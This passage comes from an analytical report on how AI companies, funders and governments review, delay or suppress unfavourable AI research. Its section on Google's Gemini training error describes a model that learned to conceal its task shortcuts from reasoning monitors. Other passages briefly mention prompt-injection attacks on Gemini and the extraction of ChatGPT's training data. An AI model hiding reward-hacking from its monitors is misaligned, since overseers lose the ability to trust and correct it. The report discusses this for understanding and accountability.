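The number of published reports also depends on how often models misbehave and how hard companies search, so it can't settle the question. A better measure would be the share of incidents known inside a lab that it makes public, before and after a scandal, but only someone with access to the lab's internal records could calculate it. It would also help to know the delay between discovery and publication, and to compare the reports a lab makes unprompted with those it makes after a journalist calls. In the wiki case, the European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it an incident report, which the AI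 Act may have required, but has declined to say when the report arrived. If it arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI was keeping the incident from the public but not from its regulator.

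## Company review of unfavourable research

A company that fears bad press can act long before it has an incident to report, because it decides through publication review which findings its researchers may publish. Outsiders usually learn what the reviewers decided only if someone leaks it.

### How publication review works

A researcher typically enters a draft in an internal system some weeks before a conference deadline. A manager or senior scientist checks the quality of the work, and patent, privacy and security staff look for anything the company must protect. Most papers need little further review. Lawyers, policy staff and the communications department tend to join the review if a draft names one of the company's products, compares that product with a rival's, or deals with a subject that regulators and journalists are watching. Some companies also have a standing committee for difficult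 questions. The Next Web (2023) describes one at DeepMind, where machine-learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy specialists met regularly to discuss changes to research and projects that needed outside advice.

A review can end in four ways.

- Approval. The authors submit the paper as they wrote it.
- Softened wording. The authors publish the result, but reviewers have them drop a product's name, a legal risk or a gloomy sentence. Readers can't see what changed.
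- Delay. The paper comes out months later, when rivals may have caught up and customers may have moved on to a newer model than the one it describes.
- Refusal. The work stays inside the company, and the authors usually can't show it to their next employer.

Researchers soon learn to predict the outcome of company review, and stop proposing some studies. In an invented example, a researcher can study either how to make a model faster or how often it gives dangerous advice. Each study takes six months. The company approves 95 percent of papers on speed at once. Every paper on dangerous advice takes three more months of argument, which occupy the author full-time, and only half are approved. A researcher who studies only speed will publish about 1.9 papers a year, and one who studies only dangerous advice about 0.7. Researchers need publications to get their next job, so many will choose speed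 without anyone telling them to.

A company's refusal rate is a poor measure of how strict its review is, because researchers give up on papers they expect it to refuse. A company that refuses almost nothing may have a tolerant review, or its researchers may be holding back unfavourable papers.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The best-documented dispute over publication review took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They argued that ever-larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google was already using such a model, BERT, in its search engine.

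Google first approved the paper, but in November a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. On 2 December Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

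Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers a day's notice instead of the required two weeks. He also said that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Both criticisms could be correct. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Missing references are also easy to add, and conference reviewers can ask for them. The conference accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021.

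Google's offer to let the paper appear without its employees' names reveals more about its motives than the dispute over references does. Removing the names would have distanced the company from the paper's argument without correcting any errors. By the test of the untraceable owner, Google was mainly worried about its reputation. That worry can be legitimate, since a company may not want its name on work it considers poor. Google had no harm-based reason to withhold the paper, because nobody could have used it to injure anyone.

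Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a further review that year for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Other sensitive topics included China, the oil industry, insurance, self-driving cars and systems that recommend content. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

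Reuters also reported that a senior Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study of recommendation systems, but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. A draft had warned that such systems could spread disinformation, discriminate and contribute to political polarisation. The final version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. It did not credit Google's researchers, and Reuters could not find out why. In another paper, researchers toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

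Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails over a third paper, about how language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text they were trained on. Google published the finding, but only after the authors had removed a discussion of how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The company was protecting itself from lawsuits, and it released the part of the paper that an attacker could use, which a reviewer worried about harm would be expected to withhold.

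### DeepMind's rules of 2025

By 2025 Google had put its main AI research under DeepMind, and it had more to lose to rivals. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. In Ars Technica's reprint of the article, *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share papers with innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini model look bad beside others.

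Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine Google publishing its transformer work today. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, so it is understandable that the company's leaders became more cautious about publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini.

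An employee also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look like hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, saying it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws.

| DeepMind's reported practice | Most likely reason | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
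| Six-month embargo on "strategic" papers | Competition | Some of the methods might also be dangerous, but nobody gave that as the purpose |
| Reluctance to reveal innovations | Competition | Little |
| Reluctance to publish results unfavourable to Gemini | Reputation | A weakness that attackers could exploit would justify a delay |
| Blocked paper on ChatGPT | Reputation | One employee's account, which DeepMind's side disputes |

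The blocked paper on ChatGPT is the oddest case, because publishing it would have embarrassed a competitor. If the employee is right, DeepMind gave up a competitive advantage to avoid looking aggressive, or to avoid prompting OpenAI to publish flaws in Gemini. If two rivals each withhold findings about the other, both look better and their customers know less about both products. DeepMind could have withheld the paper to prevent harm until OpenAI fixed the flaw, but that reason would no longer have applied after the fix, and it isn't the one the employee gave.

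DeepMind has published research on flaws in both its own and a competitor's models. In November 2023, its researchers and several university colleagues showed that ChatGPT sometimes output pieces of its training data when asked to repeat one word forever. They had told OpenAI 90 days earlier. In May 2025, a month after the Financial Times article, DeepMind published a paper on tricking Gemini with instructions hidden in emails and other material. It described attacks that worked and defences that failed once attackers adapted to them. So the lab has no general ban on publishing unfavourable research on Gemini. But neither paper ranked Gemini below its competitors for safety, and the former researchers had complained about comparisons in particular.

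The company said that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The person close to DeepMind pointed out that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and said the changes were meant to help researchers, who had become frustrated at spending time on work that the company then refused to release for strategic or competitive reasons. Refusing a project before the research is done spares researchers that wasted work, and it also leaves no paper for anyone to leak. Researchers who disliked the change could do little to resist it except leave. One former scientist told the newspaper that being unable to publish is a career killer. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes another as saying that DeepMind now cared more about product and less about releasing research "for the general public good".

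Competition seems to explain most of the 2025 rules, and it is a legitimate reason, since no company owes its rivals its best methods. But the reason for keeping methods from rivals for six months does not justify withholding a safety comparison, from which a rival would learn only how its own product performed.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that, according to four people, OpenAI had grown hesitant to publish bad news about AI and the economy. This research contained no trade secrets. The economist Tom Cunningham had left the company that September. People who described his parting message to WIRED said he told colleagues that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left, according to beSpacific. Cunningham declined to comment, so his complaint is publicly known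 only through other people's accounts.

WIRED obtained a copy of the reply, in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it puts the technology it studies into the world, and that people therefore expect it to take responsibility for the outcome. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes the memo as saying that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on problems.

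Kwon's memo could keep results from being published if managers applied it to individual papers, although Kwon did not tell anyone to suppress them. A labour ministry can use an estimate of how many clerks will lose their jobs even if the economist who made it does not know how to help them. If the economist has to find a solution before publishing, the ministry has to wait for the estimate. Favourable findings would not face this delay because they need no solution.

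Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team advising on readiness for highly capable AI, had made a related complaint under his own name when he left the company in October 2024. He wrote that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he could not publish on all the topics he thought important. But he considered some limits reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. His complaint is more credible than most because he accepted the purpose of the review and objected to how far it had gone. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI then disbanded his team and moved its economic researchers under the company's new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

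OpenAI's publications give some support to its claim that this work covers disruption as well as benefits. In September 2025 it released a large study of what people use ChatGPT for, which Cunningham co-wrote. The same month it published GDPval, a test in which experienced professionals compare models' work with human work on real tasks from 44 occupations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5, and the graders judged its work as good as a professional's or better in nearly half of cases. OpenAI's decision to include Claude suggests that it does not publish only results that flatter it.

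Even so, GDPval measures what models can do, and OpenAI's investors have no reason to object to the results. It doesn't estimate how many people will lose work. Neither does the report that appeared around the time of WIRED's article, in which, according to DigiconAsia, OpenAI claimed that its products save business users 40 to 60 minutes a day. An employer could use an hour saved from each eight-hour day to produce more, or to employ seven people instead of eight. The four sources said that studies of job losses had become hard to publish, so a list of studies about productivity can't refute them. The company could refute them by publishing a substantial estimate of job losses. It came close to this in 2023, when OpenAI researchers and a colleague from the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about a fifth of American workers.

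If the four are right, OpenAI was protecting its reputation, partly because it feared regulation. Workers who can retrain or save money in time have more to gain from an early warning than from calm, even if a gloomy forecast might cause harmful panic. Researchers can also state how uncertain their forecast is.

### What DeepMind's staff may say

Besides reviewing papers before publication, companies use contracts to control what staff say in interviews, on social media and after they leave. DeepMind's clause against criticising the company drew public attention because of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left in October 2026 over Google's military work. Liguori told the BBC that the contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that she had decided to ignore it. According to Radar Digital, colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts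 and found the same restriction.

According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Washington Post based its 3 November report on one contract, which the newspaper read, and the accounts of two current Google employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Dozens of staff discussed the clause internally, and some referred to Orwell's *1984*. Nobody outside Google knows how many people the clause binds.

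Google's spokesperson told the Post that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google also has internal channels for concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* points out that Google has not removed the ban from old contracts, although it says it won't enforce it against people who have left. One of the employees concluded, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Alternatively, lawyers may have copied a standard clause years ago and nobody thought about it again. That would explain how the clause got into the contracts, but not why Google left it there after deciding not to use it, when a short letter to everyone who signed would resolve the matter.

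A clause that has never been enforced can still keep people quiet, because someone deciding whether to talk to a journalist has to consider what the company might do later, under other managers. British law protects some whistleblowers, but a general warning that a technology is dangerous may not qualify. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company said it had never taken anyone's shares. The public learned of the practice only when a researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and talked about it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, and Google could do the same.

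DeepMind may also have restricted discussion of extinction risk. In September 2026 the news site The Decoder reported that a former DeepMind communications officer had described a ban on discussing it. If there was a ban, it did not cover the whole company. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI and still discusses the subject with journalists, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed the statement. In April 2025 the lab published a 145-page paper on the safety of highly capable AI that gives the destruction of humanity as a clear example of severe harm. Fortune (2025) notes that the paper does not explain how this might happen.

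These facts are compatible with the officer's account. A company can let its leaders acknowledge a danger in general terms while its press office discourages other employees from discussing it. That would be a restriction meant to protect the company's reputation, and a fairly ordinary one, since most employers decide who speaks for them. It would matter more if it stopped researchers from describing specific ways their own systems could become dangerous, because outsiders can't get that information from a signed statement. Dex Hunter-Torricke, another former communications executive at DeepMind, told TIME that he "only told half the story" in his years of promoting technology companies.

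The clause has not silenced everyone who has left. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports that a former DeepMind researcher gave this warning in September 2026. But the clause may still deter people who don't feel strongly enough to take a legal risk, so that the public hears the most alarmed former employees and not the moderately worried ones.

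### Meta's research on harm to users

Meta's research on its own users is a useful comparison because courts and legislators have seen much more of the documentation. Most of the research concerns social media and virtual reality, and the people at risk were often children.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Meta, leaked internal studies, including one in which teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Within weeks Meta changed its rules for research on children, harassment and other sensitive subjects, according to documents that current and former employees gave to Congress and the Washington Post described in September 2025. Company lawyers suggested that researchers could lower the risk of such work by involving a lawyer in the study, so that legal privilege would keep it confidential, or by writing up their findings vaguely and avoiding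 words such as "illegal".

Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the day after the Post's article appeared. Sattizahn had described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in Meta's virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. By Sattizahn's account, a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording and the notes. Meta said that the employees' examples had been selected to fit a false narrative. It also said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in this part of the company since the start of 2022, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data on children under 13 if no parent has consented. Meta is right about the law, but the law would not have stopped it from keeping an anonymous note that a child had been propositioned, which could have protected other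 children.

Evidence from the courts depends less on former staff. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to hide certain messages, because its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. A month later, lawyers for American school districts made public a filing about Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The filing quotes one employee who told colleagues that the study did show a causal effect on how people compared themselves with others, and another who feared that Meta would look like the tobacco companies, which knew cigarettes were harmful and kept that to themselves.

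Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. This may be true, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. Plaintiffs also choose the most damaging messages to quote. But a flawed method would normally be a reason to run a better experiment, and the filing alleges that Meta ended the work instead.

What happened after Haugen's leak is the clearest evidence in this field that a scandal about research can lead a company to restrict research. Haugen did a public service by leaking the documents, but Meta's lawyers also learned from the leak that a written finding is a liability, and the company appears to have responded by controlling what researchers wrote down.

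### How much the testimony is worth

Outsiders have good evidence that companies screen research for its effect on their image, but the evidence of how often they do it is poor. Reuters read Google's internal pages and some of the correspondence with authors. WIRED had Kwon's memo, and the Washington Post had a DeepMind contract. Several witnesses broadly agree about DeepMind's embargo. The claim about the ChatGPT paper comes from one person, who can't be asked about it.

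Most of the witnesses are anonymous or have left. Those who leave may have a grievance, and some have a new career that benefits from the story. Hunter-Torricke, for example, now works on reining in the industry he used to promote. Contented researchers are also less likely to contact newspapers such as the Financial Times. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is unusually frank about the problem, telling readers that they can't check its descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. However, a company that forbids its current staff to speak has little reason to object that only former staff criticise it.

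Reading the refused papers would answer many questions about company review, but they rarely become public. *Stochastic Parrots* did, and readers can see that it contained no dangerous secret and that some of its claims were open to dispute. It may not be typical, because it had an outside co-author, Bender, who could publish without the company's permission, and a team made up entirely of employees has no such person. Counts of refused and published papers would also help. If DeepMind refused ten papers in a year and published several hundred, the refused share would be small but could still include most of the papers a regulator would want to read.

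Companies also have good reasons to review research. Reviewers catch errors, protect users' data, keep software flaws confidential until they are fixed, and stop employees from giving away expensive inventions. Many readers will take a paper with a company's name on it as the company's opinion, so it is fair for the company to want it to be right. Review for accuracy is distinctive because it tones down claims that exaggerate how well a product works as well as claims that exaggerate how badly. None of the accounts from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI describes a reviewer who asked for less enthusiasm, though such requests may go unreported because nobody thinks them worth leaking.

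### A training error that Google reported itself

Companies sometimes publish research that embarrasses them. On 13 October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a mistake in one of Google's own training runs. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well. This in effect trained the model to hide its shortcuts from monitors. It discussed them openly 61 percent less often, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

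As with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, outsiders would not have discovered this if the company had not reported it. The admission shows customers and regulators that one of the most careful labs can damage its own main safety check without intending to, and a lawyer could quote it after a future accident. Google also included the numbers, which make the admission more damaging but also make it useful to other developers who might be making the same mistake.

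Disclosing the error probably did Google little harm, however. The error had hurt nobody, and the disclosure revealed no secret, because OpenAI had published a similar finding in March 2025, that a model punished for bad thoughts learns to conceal them. The error also supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning, and Google cited the run as an example of why it has that policy. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan likewise argue, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, the lab's outlet for essays on advanced AI, that developers must preserve their ability to read a model's reasoning. A reviewer in the communications department could have approved the disclosure because the lesson of the mistake supported Google's policy.

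Still, this unfavourable result about Google's own work was published with the figures intact, which is evidence against the view that the company's reviewers suppress every unflattering safety result. The former DeepMind scientists made a narrower claim, that the lab was especially reluctant to show Gemini doing worse than its rivals. The published result neither supports nor weakens that claim, because it concerns a training error and not a comparison with a rival.

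## How funders influence what gets studied and published

University researchers and independent testers can publish without asking a company's communications department, but they depend on others for salaries, computing power and access to models. The people who supply these can influence what the public learns even if they don't read drafts.

### Four routes of influence

A funder can choose which questions and which people to fund, and it can write terms about publication into the contract. Even if the funder does nothing to influence them, researchers may soften their criticism because they hope for the next grant.

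| Route | Example | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | A company pays for work on faster models but not on job losses | Compare the proposals it received with those it accepted |
| Choice of people | A foundation supports researchers who already share its worries | Check what they had published before their first grant |
| Contract terms | A sponsor must approve any mention of its name | Read the contract |
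| Self-censorship | A professor cuts a criticism while an application is pending | Survey researchers anonymously, or compare their work before and after they stop needing the money |

Contract terms are the only form of funder influence that leaves a document stating the restriction. Funders may discuss their other choices in internal memos, but outsiders seldom see those without a leak or a lawsuit. Public lists of grants are of limited help because they omit failed applications and those that researchers never wrote.

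Funders can bias a field through their choice of grantees, even if every researcher in it is honest. Suppose some researchers test chatbots for bad medical advice with short, clear questions, on which chatbots do well, while others use long, rambling conversations, on which they do badly. If a company funds only the researchers who use short questions, they can hire students and run more tests. After a few years, most published results will make chatbots look good, even though the company never asked anyone to change a result and its money didn't change any grantee's mind. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this industrial selection.

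### Technology companies and universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined how many academics take money from large technology companies. The Abdallas searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors they could classify, 77 (52 percent) had received such money at some point in their careers. Among professors who had published a paper on the ethics of AI since 2015, the share was 19 out of 33 (58 percent). When the Abdallas also counted student funding and past jobs, including internships, it rose to 32 out of 33.

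These percentages leave out the 118 professors whose websites had too little information about their funding. If none of them had taken company money, the overall share would be 29 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 73 percent. The true share is probably below 52 percent, because one line on a website can show that a professor took a grant, while ruling it out requires a full CV. The four universities are among the richest in the field, and the Abdallas warn against generalising from them.

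Companies seem to have paid AI researchers in general, including ethicists, rather than targeting their critics. The 58 percent figure for ethicists matches the share among all professors working on AI, which was 48 out of 83.

The study measures who received money but not what effect it had. One of its two authors interned at Google, which counts as an industry tie under the broadest measure, and he still co-wrote the paper.

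The Abdallas rely on a comparison with tobacco to explain the effect of the money. From 1954, American cigarette companies paid for outside research through a committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked for studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. They also funded basic cancer research, which was useful to science and did not threaten cigarette sales. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

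The comparison with tobacco works best for the choice of research questions. A technology company can likewise pay for good work on the mathematics of fairness while nobody pays for work on whether police should use its software. The comparison is much weaker on intent. Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal documents public, but no similar archive exists for AI grants, so the Abdallas don't claim that technology companies are trying to manipulate academics. They also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than a death from cancer. They say they chose tobacco partly because readers' dislike of it makes them take conflicts of interest more seriously, which may make it useful for teaching but doesn't add to the evidence.

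*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. Funding could explain this pattern, but so could companies' review of their employees' papers before publication, or the fact that companies know most about building models. In a neighbouring field, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the research on social media in top journals had disclosable ties to the industry, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Nobody seems to have made the most important comparison, between the results of company-funded and independently funded tests of the same AI models.

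### The measured effect in drug trials

Medical researchers have made that comparison many times. Most reports of drug trials name the funder, and trials of one type of drug are similar enough to combine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the largest summary, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In it, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials.

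Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would therefore expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for side effects was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to tell whether sponsorship made a difference. An earlier version of the review, summarised in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, reported that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms.

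Sponsored trials did about as well as other trials on the usual measures of quality, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug. The bias therefore probably comes from choices that those measures don't cover, such as testing a drug against too low a dose of a competing drug, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

Part of the difference may come from when companies fund trials rather than from bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, in a sample of these trials, results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those that industry paid for alone and 80 percent of those it paid for in part. But a company normally pays for a big trial only after smaller ones have gone well, so most of its big trials should have favourable results. Outside medicine the samples are small. *Relationship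 between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a study of reviews on artificial sweeteners and weight, found favourable results in three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies and in one of the 23 with no industry sponsor, a ratio of about 17 with an interval from 2 to 127.

Funding probably influences AI research much as it does medical research. A lab that pays for a test can suggest the benchmark, the rival model and the amount of computing power, and each choice can favor its product without anyone cheating. Reviewers who check whether a paper is sound won't notice, just as they don't in medicine.

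But I would not apply the figure of 1.27 to AI research. One reason is that a drug company always wants studies to find that its drug works and is safe, whereas an AI lab can benefit from a finding that its model is dangerously good at hacking.

A drug company pays for a trial of one product, with regulatory approval at stake, while many company grants to AI professors are gifts for general research. Such gifts may have little effect on individual results and more on which topics researchers choose. Biased results are also easier to catch in AI than in medicine, because anyone with access to a model can repeat a test in days, while a new medical trial takes years.

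### Access as a form of funding

Researchers who want to test a lab's newest model need the lab's cooperation as well as money. If one foundation turns them down, they can try another, but only OpenAI can give them access to an unreleased OpenAI model. Abdalla and Abdalla similarly noted that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open systems they treat as trade secrets.

The testing nonprofit METR has said that it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI shared unusually sensitive information about the model on the condition that its communications and legal staff could approve the text. METR disclosed this condition and said that it had accepted no such condition for its other published reports. The arrangement may well have been worthwhile, since METR learned things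 that no outsider could have learned otherwise, but such conditions may leave the evaluators who know most about a model with the least freedom to publish what they learn.

Contract terms caused more trouble for Epoch AI, the group that later reviewed the evidence on Mythos. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, kept secret so that companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2 percent. Around the same time, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

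In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to how little people had known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. OpenAI would get only the questions for that set.

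The public did not know before 20 December that OpenAI was paying, or before January that it had the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI could always have told the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised under the post, writing that the group should have negotiated harder and made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal.

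Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. Several commenters thought this missed the point, because a lab can improve its models without training on the answers by testing dozens of experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever methods score best. OpenAI could do this whenever it liked, an advantage its rivals lacked. Some contributors might have refused to take part had they known.

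Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said the group couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had put on sale, which solved about 10 percent of the problems. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power in December, and the set of problems had since changed, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But it shows why readers needed to know who had run the first test and who held the answers.

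Naming the sponsor could not have hurt anyone, so OpenAI did not need secrecy to prevent harm. It may have had a competitive reason, since a rival could have guessed from the contract what OpenAI was working on. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the secrecy made the eventual publicity worse. Epoch AI promised to disclose funding and data access to the public, and to contributors before they start work.

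### Philanthropy and the charge of alarmism

Epoch AI now lists its funders on its *Our Funding* page. The largest listed is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its listed grants to Epoch AI since June 2022 total about $48 million, nearly half of it from October 2026. Coefficient Giving also funds so much other AI safety work that many researchers in the field have received one of its grants or hope to.

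A foundation that doesn't sell AI models may still want research to confirm its beliefs. Coefficient Giving believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics suspect that it rewards researchers who agree. But it also has ties to the labs. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic.

*Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 LessWrong post, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for research "that is always going to give the same result". The post criticised a group of policy papers, almost all with funding from Open Philanthropy, which argued that openly released language models could help terrorists make biological weapons. It traced the papers' citations and found very little evidence for this claim. The best evidence came from Anthropic, which had not let outsiders see its data. Much of the rest came from one experiment, in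 which participants pretended to want a dangerous virus and got help from an open model with its safeguards removed. The experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the model had added.

One of the experiment's authors conceded that, without a comparison group, the paper could not show that existing open models increased the risk, but said its main claim concerned future models, which would be more capable and make fewer mistakes. This is a fair defence of the worry, but the experiment could provide little evidence about models that did not yet exist. A commenter under *Propaganda or Science* agreed that the research seemed biased and some of its claims sloppy, but thought the post exaggerated in places and understated the case for concern.

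Another reply was that Open Philanthropy had also paid for work arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk and that restricting access to models would not help much. The post had left this out. In the discussion of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a commenter pointed to a controlled experiment then under way at the think tank RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. RAND published a reassuring result in January 2024. Teams that planned an imaginary attack with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone.

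The post's statistic is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A foundation that funds nine out of ten papers on a subject will fund about nine out of ten of the bad ones, even if its judgement is excellent. To show bias, critics would need to compare its grantees' papers with those of other researchers, or find that grantees with reassuring results had more trouble getting their next grant. Coefficient Giving could help by publishing the applications it turned down, with the applicants' consent.

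It is reasonable to suspect that the foundation's concerns influenced the choice of people and questions, but the dispute produced no sign that the foundation altered a finding. A foundation that worries about catastrophe will naturally look for researchers who think catastrophe is worth studying. Companies have reason to prefer reassuring findings, but the two biases don't cancel out because they affect different subjects. Philanthropists have paid for a lot of work on biological weapons and loss of control, while a harm that interests neither group may not get studied. The dispute also concerned the models of 2023, so it doesn't show how much the far more capable models of late 2026 would help an attacker.

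### Political pressure on government research

Public funders have no product to protect, but they depend on politicians for their budgets. In October 2024 the US standards agency NIST took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which researchers attack a system to find its faults. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the teams found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal data. The teams also found that some categories in NIST's own guidance on AI risk were too vague to use.

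NIST never published the report on AI vulnerabilities. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult even under President Biden. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team had written the report and that it was never published. The participant gave the date, January 2025, and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

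If WIRED's sources are right, officials withheld the report without being ordered to, because they guessed that the incoming administration would dislike it. Self-censorship of this kind leaves no written record. The officials may have guessed wrong, since the administration's July 2025 AI plan called for similar exercises. None of WIRED's sources mentioned a concern that publishing the report could cause harm. Such a concern would have justified withholding the details of the attacks until the companies had fixed the flaws, but not the whole report. NIST and its parent department declined to comment.

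By late 2026 the government was withholding the rules for testing AI models as well as the results. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which labs give officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details. They have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because labs could otherwise prepare for them. It is much harder to see how disclosing who runs the tests, or what happens when a model fails, could hurt the public. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the test a model passed was demanding.

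### Investors and Anthropic's sale of shares

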